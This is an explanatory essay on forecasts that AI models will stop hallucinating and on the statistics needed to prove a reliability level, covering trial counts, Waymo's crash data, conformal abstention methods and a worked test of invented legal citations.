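Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up, a forecast that almost any improvement would satisfy. His company, NewsGuard, had tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on a sample of known false stories and found that they repeated the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. He could have predicted a figure for the same test a year later, which anyone could then have checked. NewsGuard also licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in a chatbot, so he had a commercial interest in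 the remedy he recommended.

### Claims that the problem was already solved

By 2025 some executives were making claims about current models. That May, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though he said the answer depended on the measure. He added that they hallucinate "in more surprising ways", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that he repeated the claim at a conference in Paris, and limits it to "well-defined factual settings".

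To test this, someone would have to give people and models the same questions under the same conditions. SimpleQA provides part of that comparison. OpenAI had a trainer answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and 94.4% of the answers matched the reference answers. GPT-5-thinking later scored 95.1% with web search, but without search it got 40% of the questions wrong. Few people could name the winner of an obscure engineering award from memory either, but most would say they didn't know. A person can therefore know far less than a model and still make fewer factual errors.

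Amodei was right that the answer depends on the measure, but he didn't choose one, so his claim can't be scored. His remark about surprising errors may matter more to users. People know roughly where a tired colleague is likely to slip, so they know what to check, but they have less experience with the mistakes a model tends to make.

In November 2024 (ITC.ua, 2024), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Hong Kong that the industry was "several years away" from answers that "you largely trust". He saw more computing power as part of the solution (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*). But on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable*, 2026), he told the television channel CNBC, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating."

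Taken literally, the second statement was false. In the same month, Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, on which the best configuration had a hallucination rate of 30.2%. Their definition is strict and their questions are hard, but a single hallucination is enough to disprove the claim that models no longer hallucinate. OpenAI was still announcing large cuts in factual errors in August and September, so there were still errors to cut.

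The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* allows that Huang may have meant AI hallucinates "significantly less". That is probably true but too vague to score. The article adds that if Huang had been right, companies could fully automate legal advice and deploy AI-written code without review. It also notes that Nvidia profits when its customers buy more chips, and that investors were worried about those customers' spending at the time.

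Huang's earlier, more cautious forecast of "several years" may have been too pessimistic for some tasks. GPT-5-thinking, which scored 95.1% on short questions with search, came out nine months after he spoke. His forecast still looks reasonable for questions about legal cases, where the two leading models in HalluHard failed on about a third of claims even with search.

### Whether errors can be eliminated

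Optimists can point to OpenAI's measured declines in 2026, and to web search, which halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists other methods OpenAI uses, including calculators, databases and separate fact-checking systems. It also describes a Stanford mathematician who spent a year giving OpenAI's models the same unsolved problem. Earlier models gave wrong answers, but the latest one responded that it couldn't solve the problem. One case is weak evidence, but optimists expect this behaviour to spread.

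Some also think that error rates can rise because models attempt more answers. One advocate of faster adoption told Axios that o3 would hallucinate more because it takes "more swings at the plate". That fits o3's results on PersonQA, but more than half of the additional answers it gave compared with o1 were wrong, so it was reasonable for o1 to decline many of those questions.

Sceptics reply that errors have persisted through every improvement so far, and some add a mathematical argument. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a program that turns each question into an answer, and truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if every version of it gets at least one question wrong.

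Their proof uses a method called diagonalization. All existing language models belong to a class of programs that can, in principle, form a numbered list, and so do all possible questions. Xu and colleagues then construct a truth function that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

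| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model C | No | No | **No** |
| Constructed truth | No | No | Yes |

Each model is wrong on the question in bold. The list can be infinite and include every version of every model, so every version gets at least one question wrong. A second theorem makes the true answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, which leaves every model wrong on infinitely many questions. A third theorem applies to any single model that a computer could run. A model therefore can't remove all of its errors just by checking its own work.

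The proof's weak point is that Xu and colleagues construct the truth after seeing the models' answers. They prove that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but a model only has to be right in ours. A program that adds numbers correctly and says "I don't know" to everything else answers sums it has never seen before, and it would be wrong only in a world with different arithmetic.

Xu and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. But once it answers a question from outside its training data, it will be wrong in some possible world. They also say their third theorem doesn't apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. Most of the chatbots people use can now search the web.

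The argument identifies some questions that models must get wrong if they try to answer them. One example is a request to list every string of a given length made from two letters. There are eight strings of length three but more than a trillion of length 40, and no current model or person could write them all out. An honest system would explain why it can't do the task, and that would not be a factual error.

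The theorems don't show how often errors will occur either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar proof to call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", but infinitely many errors can still be rare. A model that failed only on questions numbered 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by finding a single truth function for which every model hallucinates, yet still holds that hallucinations can be made negligible in practice. Inevitability can be a very weak claim. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* observes, a model that gives every possible sentence some probability, as language models commonly do, has some chance of producing a false one. Hallucination would be inevitable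 in this sense even if it happened only once in a trillion answers.

The better objection to the optimists is that a model can avoid errors by abstaining, but may have to abstain often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could also avoid errors by copying passages from an error-free library, but it would be little use for new questions. They cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce many valid ones. Models also don't yet choose well when to abstain, as the SimpleQA results of the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini showed.

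A new kind of model may not solve the problem either. The Decoder blames hallucinations on the probability-based design of language models and says that startups are looking for alternatives. But Kalai and colleagues' analysis applies to any system that learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, so a different design trained for the same purpose could make the same errors.

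### The march of nines and self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy takes a middle position with his "march of nines", in which reliability keeps improving but each nine takes as much work as the last. In about 2014, a car from the company now called Waymo drove him around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought self-driving technology was very close. When Patel suggested in October 2025 that self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that the first demonstrations dated from the 1980s and that the work still wasn't finished.

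His figures allow a rough test of the rule. Two or three nines in five years is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. If the 2014 car could complete 90% of ten-mile trips without a mistake, it had one nine. Patel's figure for human drivers is one mistake every 400,000 miles, or one in 40,000 such trips, which is about 4.6 nines. The car would then have needed 3.6 more nines, so the rule predicts human-level driving between 2020 and 2023.

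By late 2025 driverless cars were carrying passengers, but Karpathy described the deployments as small and uneconomical. He suspected that remote staff did more than the public realized, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. The rule explains why a perfect demonstration came many years before a product. It doesn't account for further delays from cost, law and insurance, which Karpathy also expects for AI.

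This is a weak test, because nobody measured the number of nines. One perfect trip doesn't establish a 90% success rate, and Karpathy was unsure whether his team had gained two nines or three. The rule is also about work rather than time, so a laboratory that doubled its effort could get the next nine in half the time.

Karpathy's march of nines is more optimistic than it sounds. If every nine takes the same work, each unit of effort cuts errors by the same proportion, as on a steady halving curve. But if a language model's remaining errors are like the rare software faults described earlier, later nines will take much more work than his rule implies.

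Patel questioned whether self-driving cars are a good guide to AI. Engineers spent much of their time teaching cars to recognize their surroundings, whereas language models already have a broad understanding of many subjects. Moving a model into a new profession might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Running another copy of a model also costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software can spread much faster than anything physical, but thought the models' understanding still had many gaps.

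They also discussed the harm that failures can cause. A car can kill someone, so its makers need many nines of reliability before they can sell it. Karpathy said that serious software is similar, because one security flaw can expose millions of people's private data. By the same reasoning, self-driving is a better guide to when a chatbot could give unsupervised medical advice than to when it could help someone plan a holiday.

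### Forecasts that progress overtook

Some forecasts have underestimated progress. In early 2025, METR's time horizons were doubling every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Extending that trend would have given an 80% horizon of about an hour by May 2026, but the best model then reached 3 hours 6 minutes. METR had changed its set of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

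The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the current forecasts most closely related to AI reliability. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). It asked them to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year a model would first complete 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

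| Group | Median 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for 80% success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for the year, but was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left.

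A median forecast gives even odds that the result will land above or below it, so a single result above it doesn't show that a group is biased. If most of a group's medians turned out too low over many questions, that would be stronger evidence of bias. Some panelists may also have answered after METR published the Mythos result, which would make any accurate forecasts of theirs less impressive.

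The forecasts for eight-hour tasks imply that progress will slow down. To reach eight hours, the horizon has to grow about 2.6 times from the Mythos result. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there in early 2027, and if it doubled every 4.3 months, as Moss estimates, it would get there in about November 2026. The median expert forecast is 2030. The experts may be too pessimistic again, or they may doubt, with good reason, that the trend will continue. The result will also be hard to measure, since METR's newer suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

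Even a correct forecast here would not establish when reliable AI will arrive. A model with an 80% success rate still fails one task in five, which is short of even one nine (90%). The tasks are also in software, so the horizon is weak evidence of whether a chatbot gets facts right.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast of reliable AI needs a task, a definition of failure, a level of reliability, a judge and a date. Most of the forecasts above lack at least three of these. *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a question on which people bet play money, also lacks at least three. Bettors at one point put the chance at 8%. The question grew out of the linguist Emily Bender's 2023 remark that the problem "isn't fixable". Her remark has no date or level, so no amount of gradual improvement could prove her wrong.

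| Forecast | Task | Failure | Level | Judge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | None | "Hallucination" | "Much, much better" | None | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| Suleyman, 2023 | None | "Hallucination" | 20%, according to Marcus | None | "By 2025" |
| Huang, 2024 | None | An answer people can't trust | "Largely" | None | "Several years" |
| Play-money market | None | "Hallucination" | "Fixed" | The question's author | End of 2025 |
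| Median expert, 2026 | Software tasks of 8 hours or more | Not completing the task | 80% success | METR | 2030 |

Who judges a forecast matters because standards can change. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a detailed definition for its question about artificial general intelligence, which includes outperforming 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. But the question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, by which time the panelists may read the definition more strictly or loosely than they do today.

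A scorable forecast about factual accuracy could read: "There is a 70% chance that, on 31 December 2027, the free version of ChatGPT, with web search on, will make a major factual error in fewer than 1% of its answers to 5,000 new questions from patients about their medicines. It will decline no more than 10% of the questions. Three pharmacists, whom OpenAI neither chooses nor pays, will judge the answers by majority vote."

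The limit on declined questions stops a model from succeeding by refusing to answer. The pharmacists would also need a written definition of a major error before they saw any answers, or they could end up in the same argument as Marcus and Suleyman.

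## What evidence would show that a reliability level has been reached

Whether a forecast like the one about patients' medicines comes true depends only on the share of errors in the sample. A model whose true rate of major errors was 1.1% would still make fewer than 50 errors in 5,000 answers more than one time in five, and the forecast would then come true by luck. Evidence that a system has reached a reliability level has to be a result that a less reliable system would be unlikely to produce.

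The first step is to make a testable claim. Besides the elements described earlier (a defined failure, a use profile, an exact configuration and a maximum failure rate), the claim must include a confidence level and how severe a failure must be to count. At 95% confidence, a system that falls short of the claimed level passes the test no more than 5% of the time. A claim such as "Our assistant is 99.9% accurate" includes only the rate.

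### How many clean trials it takes

The simplest test is a long run without a failure. If a system fails on a share p of trials, and each trial is independent, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 0.1%, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,995 trials after rounding up.

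| Level claimed | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A good approximation at 95% confidence is 3 ÷ p, so each extra nine takes ten times as many trials.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system that fails once in 5,000 trials on average has one-fifth the failure rate that a 99.9% claim allows, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Allowing a few failures makes the test less likely to reject such a system but requires more trials.

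| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show 99.9% | Chance that a system failing once in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 75% |
| 3 | About 7,800 | 93% |

The tester has to choose the number of failures allowed before the test begins. Suppose the tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to about 4,700. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials then has two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6% of the time. The test's real confidence level is therefore about 92%.

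Grading mistakes increase the number of trials needed. If the grader misses a fifth of errors, a true failure rate of 0.1% looks like 0.08%, and the tester needs about 3,700 clean trials instead of 3,000. False alarms matter less here than they do when a laboratory estimates an error rate, because a person can recheck them. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of correct answers will flag only about 60 in 3,000. A grader that misses one kind of error every time is much worse, because no number of trials will reveal that error.

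### What the trials have to resemble

A test with no errors supports a reliability claim only for the mix of questions in that test. Suppose an accounting assistant answers 3,000 questions correctly, and 1% of them concern inheritance. Those 30 correct answers are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on inheritance questions. A firm that asked about inheritance half the time could get wrong answers to almost 5% of its questions, even though the test appeared to show 99.9% reliability.

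Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and engineers had no way to convert a test result from one environment to another. A tester who wants to make a claim about reliability at a particular firm therefore has to draw questions from that firm's work.

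Trials that fail together also provide less evidence than independent ones, as do several claims from one answer. If a laboratory words each of 300 questions in ten ways, and the model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, then 3,000 trials without an error count as only 300. That is enough to show 99% reliability but not 99.9%.

### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after watching a system run for a long time without failing. If that person started with no opinion about the system and has seen t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

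t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

One formula gives a system that has run without failure only an even chance of lasting as long again. By that formula, an assistant that has given 3,000 answers without a failure has a 50% chance of giving another 3,000 without one. This is consistent with being 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one answer in 1,000, because a system just inside that limit would probably fail about three times in 3,000 answers.

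By this formula, it would take a very long time to show that a system almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini consider the airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But an observer with no prior opinion would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without one to conclude that it had an even chance of running for another billion without one.

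Strong prior evidence can shorten the test, but then nearly all the confidence in the result comes from that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours. The engineer essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. One copy of the system would need about 1.14 million years of testing to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would need about 114 years.

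Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for real users to ask questions. Butler and Finelli found that testing faster than real use can make a great difference. If a system receives one input a month in service but each test takes a tenth of a second, all the tests together would take 16 days. But they also point out that someone has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

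Grading is the main obstacle to showing that a language model has reached a given reliability level. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check an answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. Showing six nines (99.9999%) would take about three million answers and 125 years of work. Automatic graders are faster, but they have to make mistakes less often than the model does, or people have to recheck every answer they flag.

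### What Waymo's mileage shows

Self-driving cars are the best-documented attempt to prove reliability through use. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to deaths on American roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the number of miles a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death is

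ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate was below the human rate. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was lower.

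Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver. The total was 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

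| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on these roads. The size of the reduction is less certain for the worst crashes, because there were only about three. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, a rise too small to show that the cars improved.

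The data also can't yet show that the cars cause fewer deaths. The 275 million miles would have to include no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human figure, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. The results also cover only some driving conditions. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's five areas also get little snow, so the figures provide little evidence of how safe the cars would be on icy roads.

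A low average could also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, which is why *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to relying on overall failure rates. Waymo's figures partly address this concern. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the human benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% below, so people outside the cars benefited too.

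Waymo's software changed many times over those 271 million miles. The company combines the results from all versions because, it says, dividing the miles between them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. The record is therefore much stronger evidence about Waymo's vehicles in general than about its latest software version.

### How much evidence survives an update

A company that updates its model every few weeks has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair weakens earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault whose severity nobody can predict. Running the repaired program for a long time without a failure restores confidence. Retraining can change a language model more than a repair changes a program, as happened with the October update to GPT-6 Luna.

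A good record of past updates helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone with no prior opinion, n successes in n attempts give the next attempt an expected chance of success of

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If a laboratory's last eight updates all met the required level, the ninth has a 90% chance of doing so. That figure can help decide which version to test, but it is far too low to replace the test. Few laboratories could claim eight successes, since the newer model did worse in four of the 11 comparisons between OpenAI models listed earlier.

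A developer may have good reasons to think a new version is no worse than the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a way to use such reasons without overstating their strength. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and bases the conclusion on the most pessimistic view consistent with them. If the assessor is 90% sure the new version is no worse, and can't say how bad it might otherwise be, tests of the old version can't raise confidence in the new one above 90%.

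Comparing the two versions directly can save more work. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of questions that only the new version gets wrong. A laboratory can therefore rerun the old test, keep the old grades wherever the new answer makes the same claims, and grade only the answers that changed. If an update changes 5% of 30,000 answers, graders have 1,500 to check.

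Comparing answers to old questions across updates works only if the questions still resemble current use and the engineers have not tuned the model on them. The method suits short answers and citations, which are easy to compare. Long answers are harder to compare because a model often words them differently each time and may add or drop claims even when nobody has updated it.

### Answering only when confident

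A developer can also lower the failure rate by having the system withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply this idea to the claims within an answer. They split the answer into claims, score the model's confidence in each one, and delete those that score below a threshold.

Researchers set the threshold for removing claims with a calibration set, which is a set of questions whose answers someone has checked. For each question, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from the answer. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, they would choose the 90th lowest of the 99 thresholds. The threshold needed for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every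 false claim from the new answer.

When Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, the share of biographies with no false claims rose from 30% to 80%, and the share of correct answers to mathematics problems from 75% to 95%. The system kept most of its original claims. Even the better result is well below two nines (99%).

For a 99.9% target, the method needs at least 999 calibration questions, and with exactly 999 it has to use the highest of their thresholds. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so with a single set of 999 there is a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 0.1%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 questions, the same number that the zero-failure rule gives.

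An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that receive reference documents and found that strict targets often left nothing useful. They recommend reporting the share of answers that still contain at least one claim, and the accuracy of only those answers.

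For whole answers, *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to answer at least a set share of questions and to get no more than a set share of those answers wrong. The procedure either certifies that the system meets both requirements or certifies nothing. Certifying a system that barely meets them takes many labelled examples, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number needed.

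Liu and colleagues ran the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings in which the questions the system received in use differed from those used for calibration. When the procedure was given the exact difference between the two sets, it certified 583 of the settings. When it had to estimate the difference, as a real company would, it certified only eight. None of the certificates was wrong. They then used one set of real questions for calibration and a set about news articles for the test, and the procedure did not certify the system. Such a result is informative, but it leaves the company without proof that its system is reliable.

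All these guarantees depend on new questions being like the calibration questions. The damage from breaking that condition varies. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, used one collection of documents to set thresholds for limiting omissions, then applied those thresholds to other collections. The guarantee no longer applied, but the violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other.

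Terven and colleagues trained a separate model to decide which answers to release. On new questions from the collection used for training, the system answered 30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a different collection, wrong answers lost so many points under their scoring rule that refusing every question would have scored higher. A company that starts serving a new kind of customer should therefore recalibrate its system before repeating its reliability claim.

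### Second checks and shared mistakes

Another way to reduce failures is to have a second system check the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. A third would reduce this to 0.1%, so a few cheap checkers would seem enough to reach any reliability level a company wanted.

Experiments with ordinary software have not supported the assumption that failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe studies in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict. Sometimes the teams made similar mistakes, but even programs with nothing in common tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

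A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy to spot and each checker misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each checker misses 91%. Each checker still misses 10% overall. But the chance that both miss an error is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%

The second checker removes only a sixth of the errors the first one missed. The checkers never influence each other, and the whole effect comes from the difference in difficulty.

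Language models trained on much of the same text may make the same factual errors, and this can include a grader and the model it grades. A check that works differently, such as looking up a citation in a database of court decisions, is more useful. The database has its own gaps and mistakes, but they have little to do with what is hard for a model.

A company can't assume that two checks fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't prove independence at very high reliability levels. Measuring how often both checks fail together takes as many trials as testing the combined system. At 99.9% reliability, a company can test the combined system directly and count its failures.

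### Assurance arguments

When testing alone can't prove a claim, engineers combine test results with other evidence in an assurance case, also called a safety case. This structured argument divides the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the smaller claims might be that its database is up to date, that it retrieves the right entry, that it reports the entry correctly and that it sends unusual questions to a pharmacist. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately.

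Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for the road. It divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and tests each new version against them. It later uses crash data to check whether that process works, but says explicitly that the data aren't meant to show that the cars are "safe enough".

A safety case can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They calculated that a good development process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate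 extreme reliability.

EU law may soon require some companies to publish part of this evidence. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

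Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a sample size or a confidence level. A provider could declare 99.9% accuracy from a test of 200 questions, and a buyer would have to ask how it arrived at the figure. The duty also depends on who uses the system. Under the Act, a tool that helps judges research the law is high-risk, but the same tool in a law firm normally would not be.

### A worked example: invented citations in legal research

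Suppose a company claims that its legal research assistant invents fewer than one citation in 1,000, and a law firm with 400 lawyers wants proof before it relies on the tool. The firm and the company would first agree on exactly what the claim covers.

| Part of the claim | Specification |
|---|---|
| Failure | A citation whose case name, court and reference don't belong to any one real decision |
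| Severity | Every invented citation counts equally, because any of them could end up in a court filing |
| Use profile | Questions that the firm's lawyers ask in their normal work |
| Configuration | One dated version of the model, with its instructions, search settings and case database |
| Level | Fewer than one in 1,000 citations |
| Confidence | 95% |

They also agree that the assistant must give at least one citation in reply to 90% of questions, so that it can't pass by refusing to answer.

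The claim covers only invented citations, so an assistant could meet it and still misdescribe real cases. Testing for that mistake requires a separate test with its own limit. The limit on invented citations also applies per citation, so if each answer contains five citations and inventions occur independently, about one answer in 200 could contain an invented citation.

The lawyers use the assistant for eight weeks and check every citation themselves before relying on it. The company doesn't change the configuration during that time. The assistant produces 200,000 citations, and the firm draws 8,200 at random from the complete log. A random draw gives a valid result for those eight weeks even if the invented citations cluster in a few answers. The result is less certain to hold for the following months, when the lawyers will be working on different cases.

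To grade the citations, software looks up each one in two case databases from different publishers. A law librarian investigates every citation the software can't match, and a second librarian confirms each one the first judges to be invented. If 5% of the citations need investigation and each takes ten minutes, the first librarian has about 70 hours of work.

To find out how many invented citations this process misses, the firm secretly adds 300 fake ones, taken from the mistakes of other models. The graders must catch at least 294. The fakes have to be as convincing as the assistant's own, or the graders will seem better than they are.

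The assistant passes if the graders find no more than three invented citations among its 8,200 and catch at least 294 of the 300 planted fakes. If the graders can catch at least 95% of inventions, an assistant that invents one citation in 1,000 has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing. If they catch a smaller share, they have less than a 1% chance of finding the required 294 fakes. Either way, an assistant that doesn't meet the claim is unlikely to pass.

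The next table shows how often different assistants would pass if the graders caught 98% of inventions.

| True rate of invented citations | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |

An assistant with half the error rate the claim allows will fail the test more often than it passes. A company that expects to pass should therefore aim for an error rate of about one in 5,000.

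The firm can't declare success until the graders have checked all 8,200 citations, but it may stop at the fourth confirmed invented citation, because the assistant can no longer pass. It may not add more citations to turn a failed test into a pass. If the company improves the assistant and tries again, the firm draws a new sample and counts the attempts, because an assistant that still invents one citation in 1,000 could have up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

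**Monitoring.** After the assistant passes, the firm checks 700 random citations a week. That is 8,400 in 12 weeks, enough to repeat the full test every quarter. If the firm finds two or more invented citations in one week, it investigates immediately. At a true rate of one invented citation in 5,000, this would happen by chance about once every two years. If the rate jumped to one in 200, each weekly check would have an 86% chance of triggering an investigation.

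If the company updates the model, the firm reruns the stored questions from the trial and compares the citations. Citations that haven't changed keep their grades, and the librarians check only the new ones. Until they finish, the lawyers go back to checking every citation themselves. The firm also draws new questions each quarter so that the test reflects the firm's current work.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the claim is false. Four invented citations in 8,200 is a rate of about one in 2,000, which would satisfy the claim if it were the true rate, but the sample is too small to be sure. The firm would have to find at least 14 to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above one in 1,000. Finding between four and 13 would leave the claim neither proven nor refuted. To learn which result it has, the firm would have to grade the whole sample instead of stopping at the fourth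 invented citation.

Frequent errors on one narrow subject could also refute the claim. Suppose a lawyer notices that the assistant often invents decisions by one small tribunal. The firm finds that 0.5% of all citations in the log are to this tribunal's decisions, and that half of those are invented. These invented citations make up 0.25% of the total, two and a half times the claimed limit, so the claim is false even if every other citation is correct.
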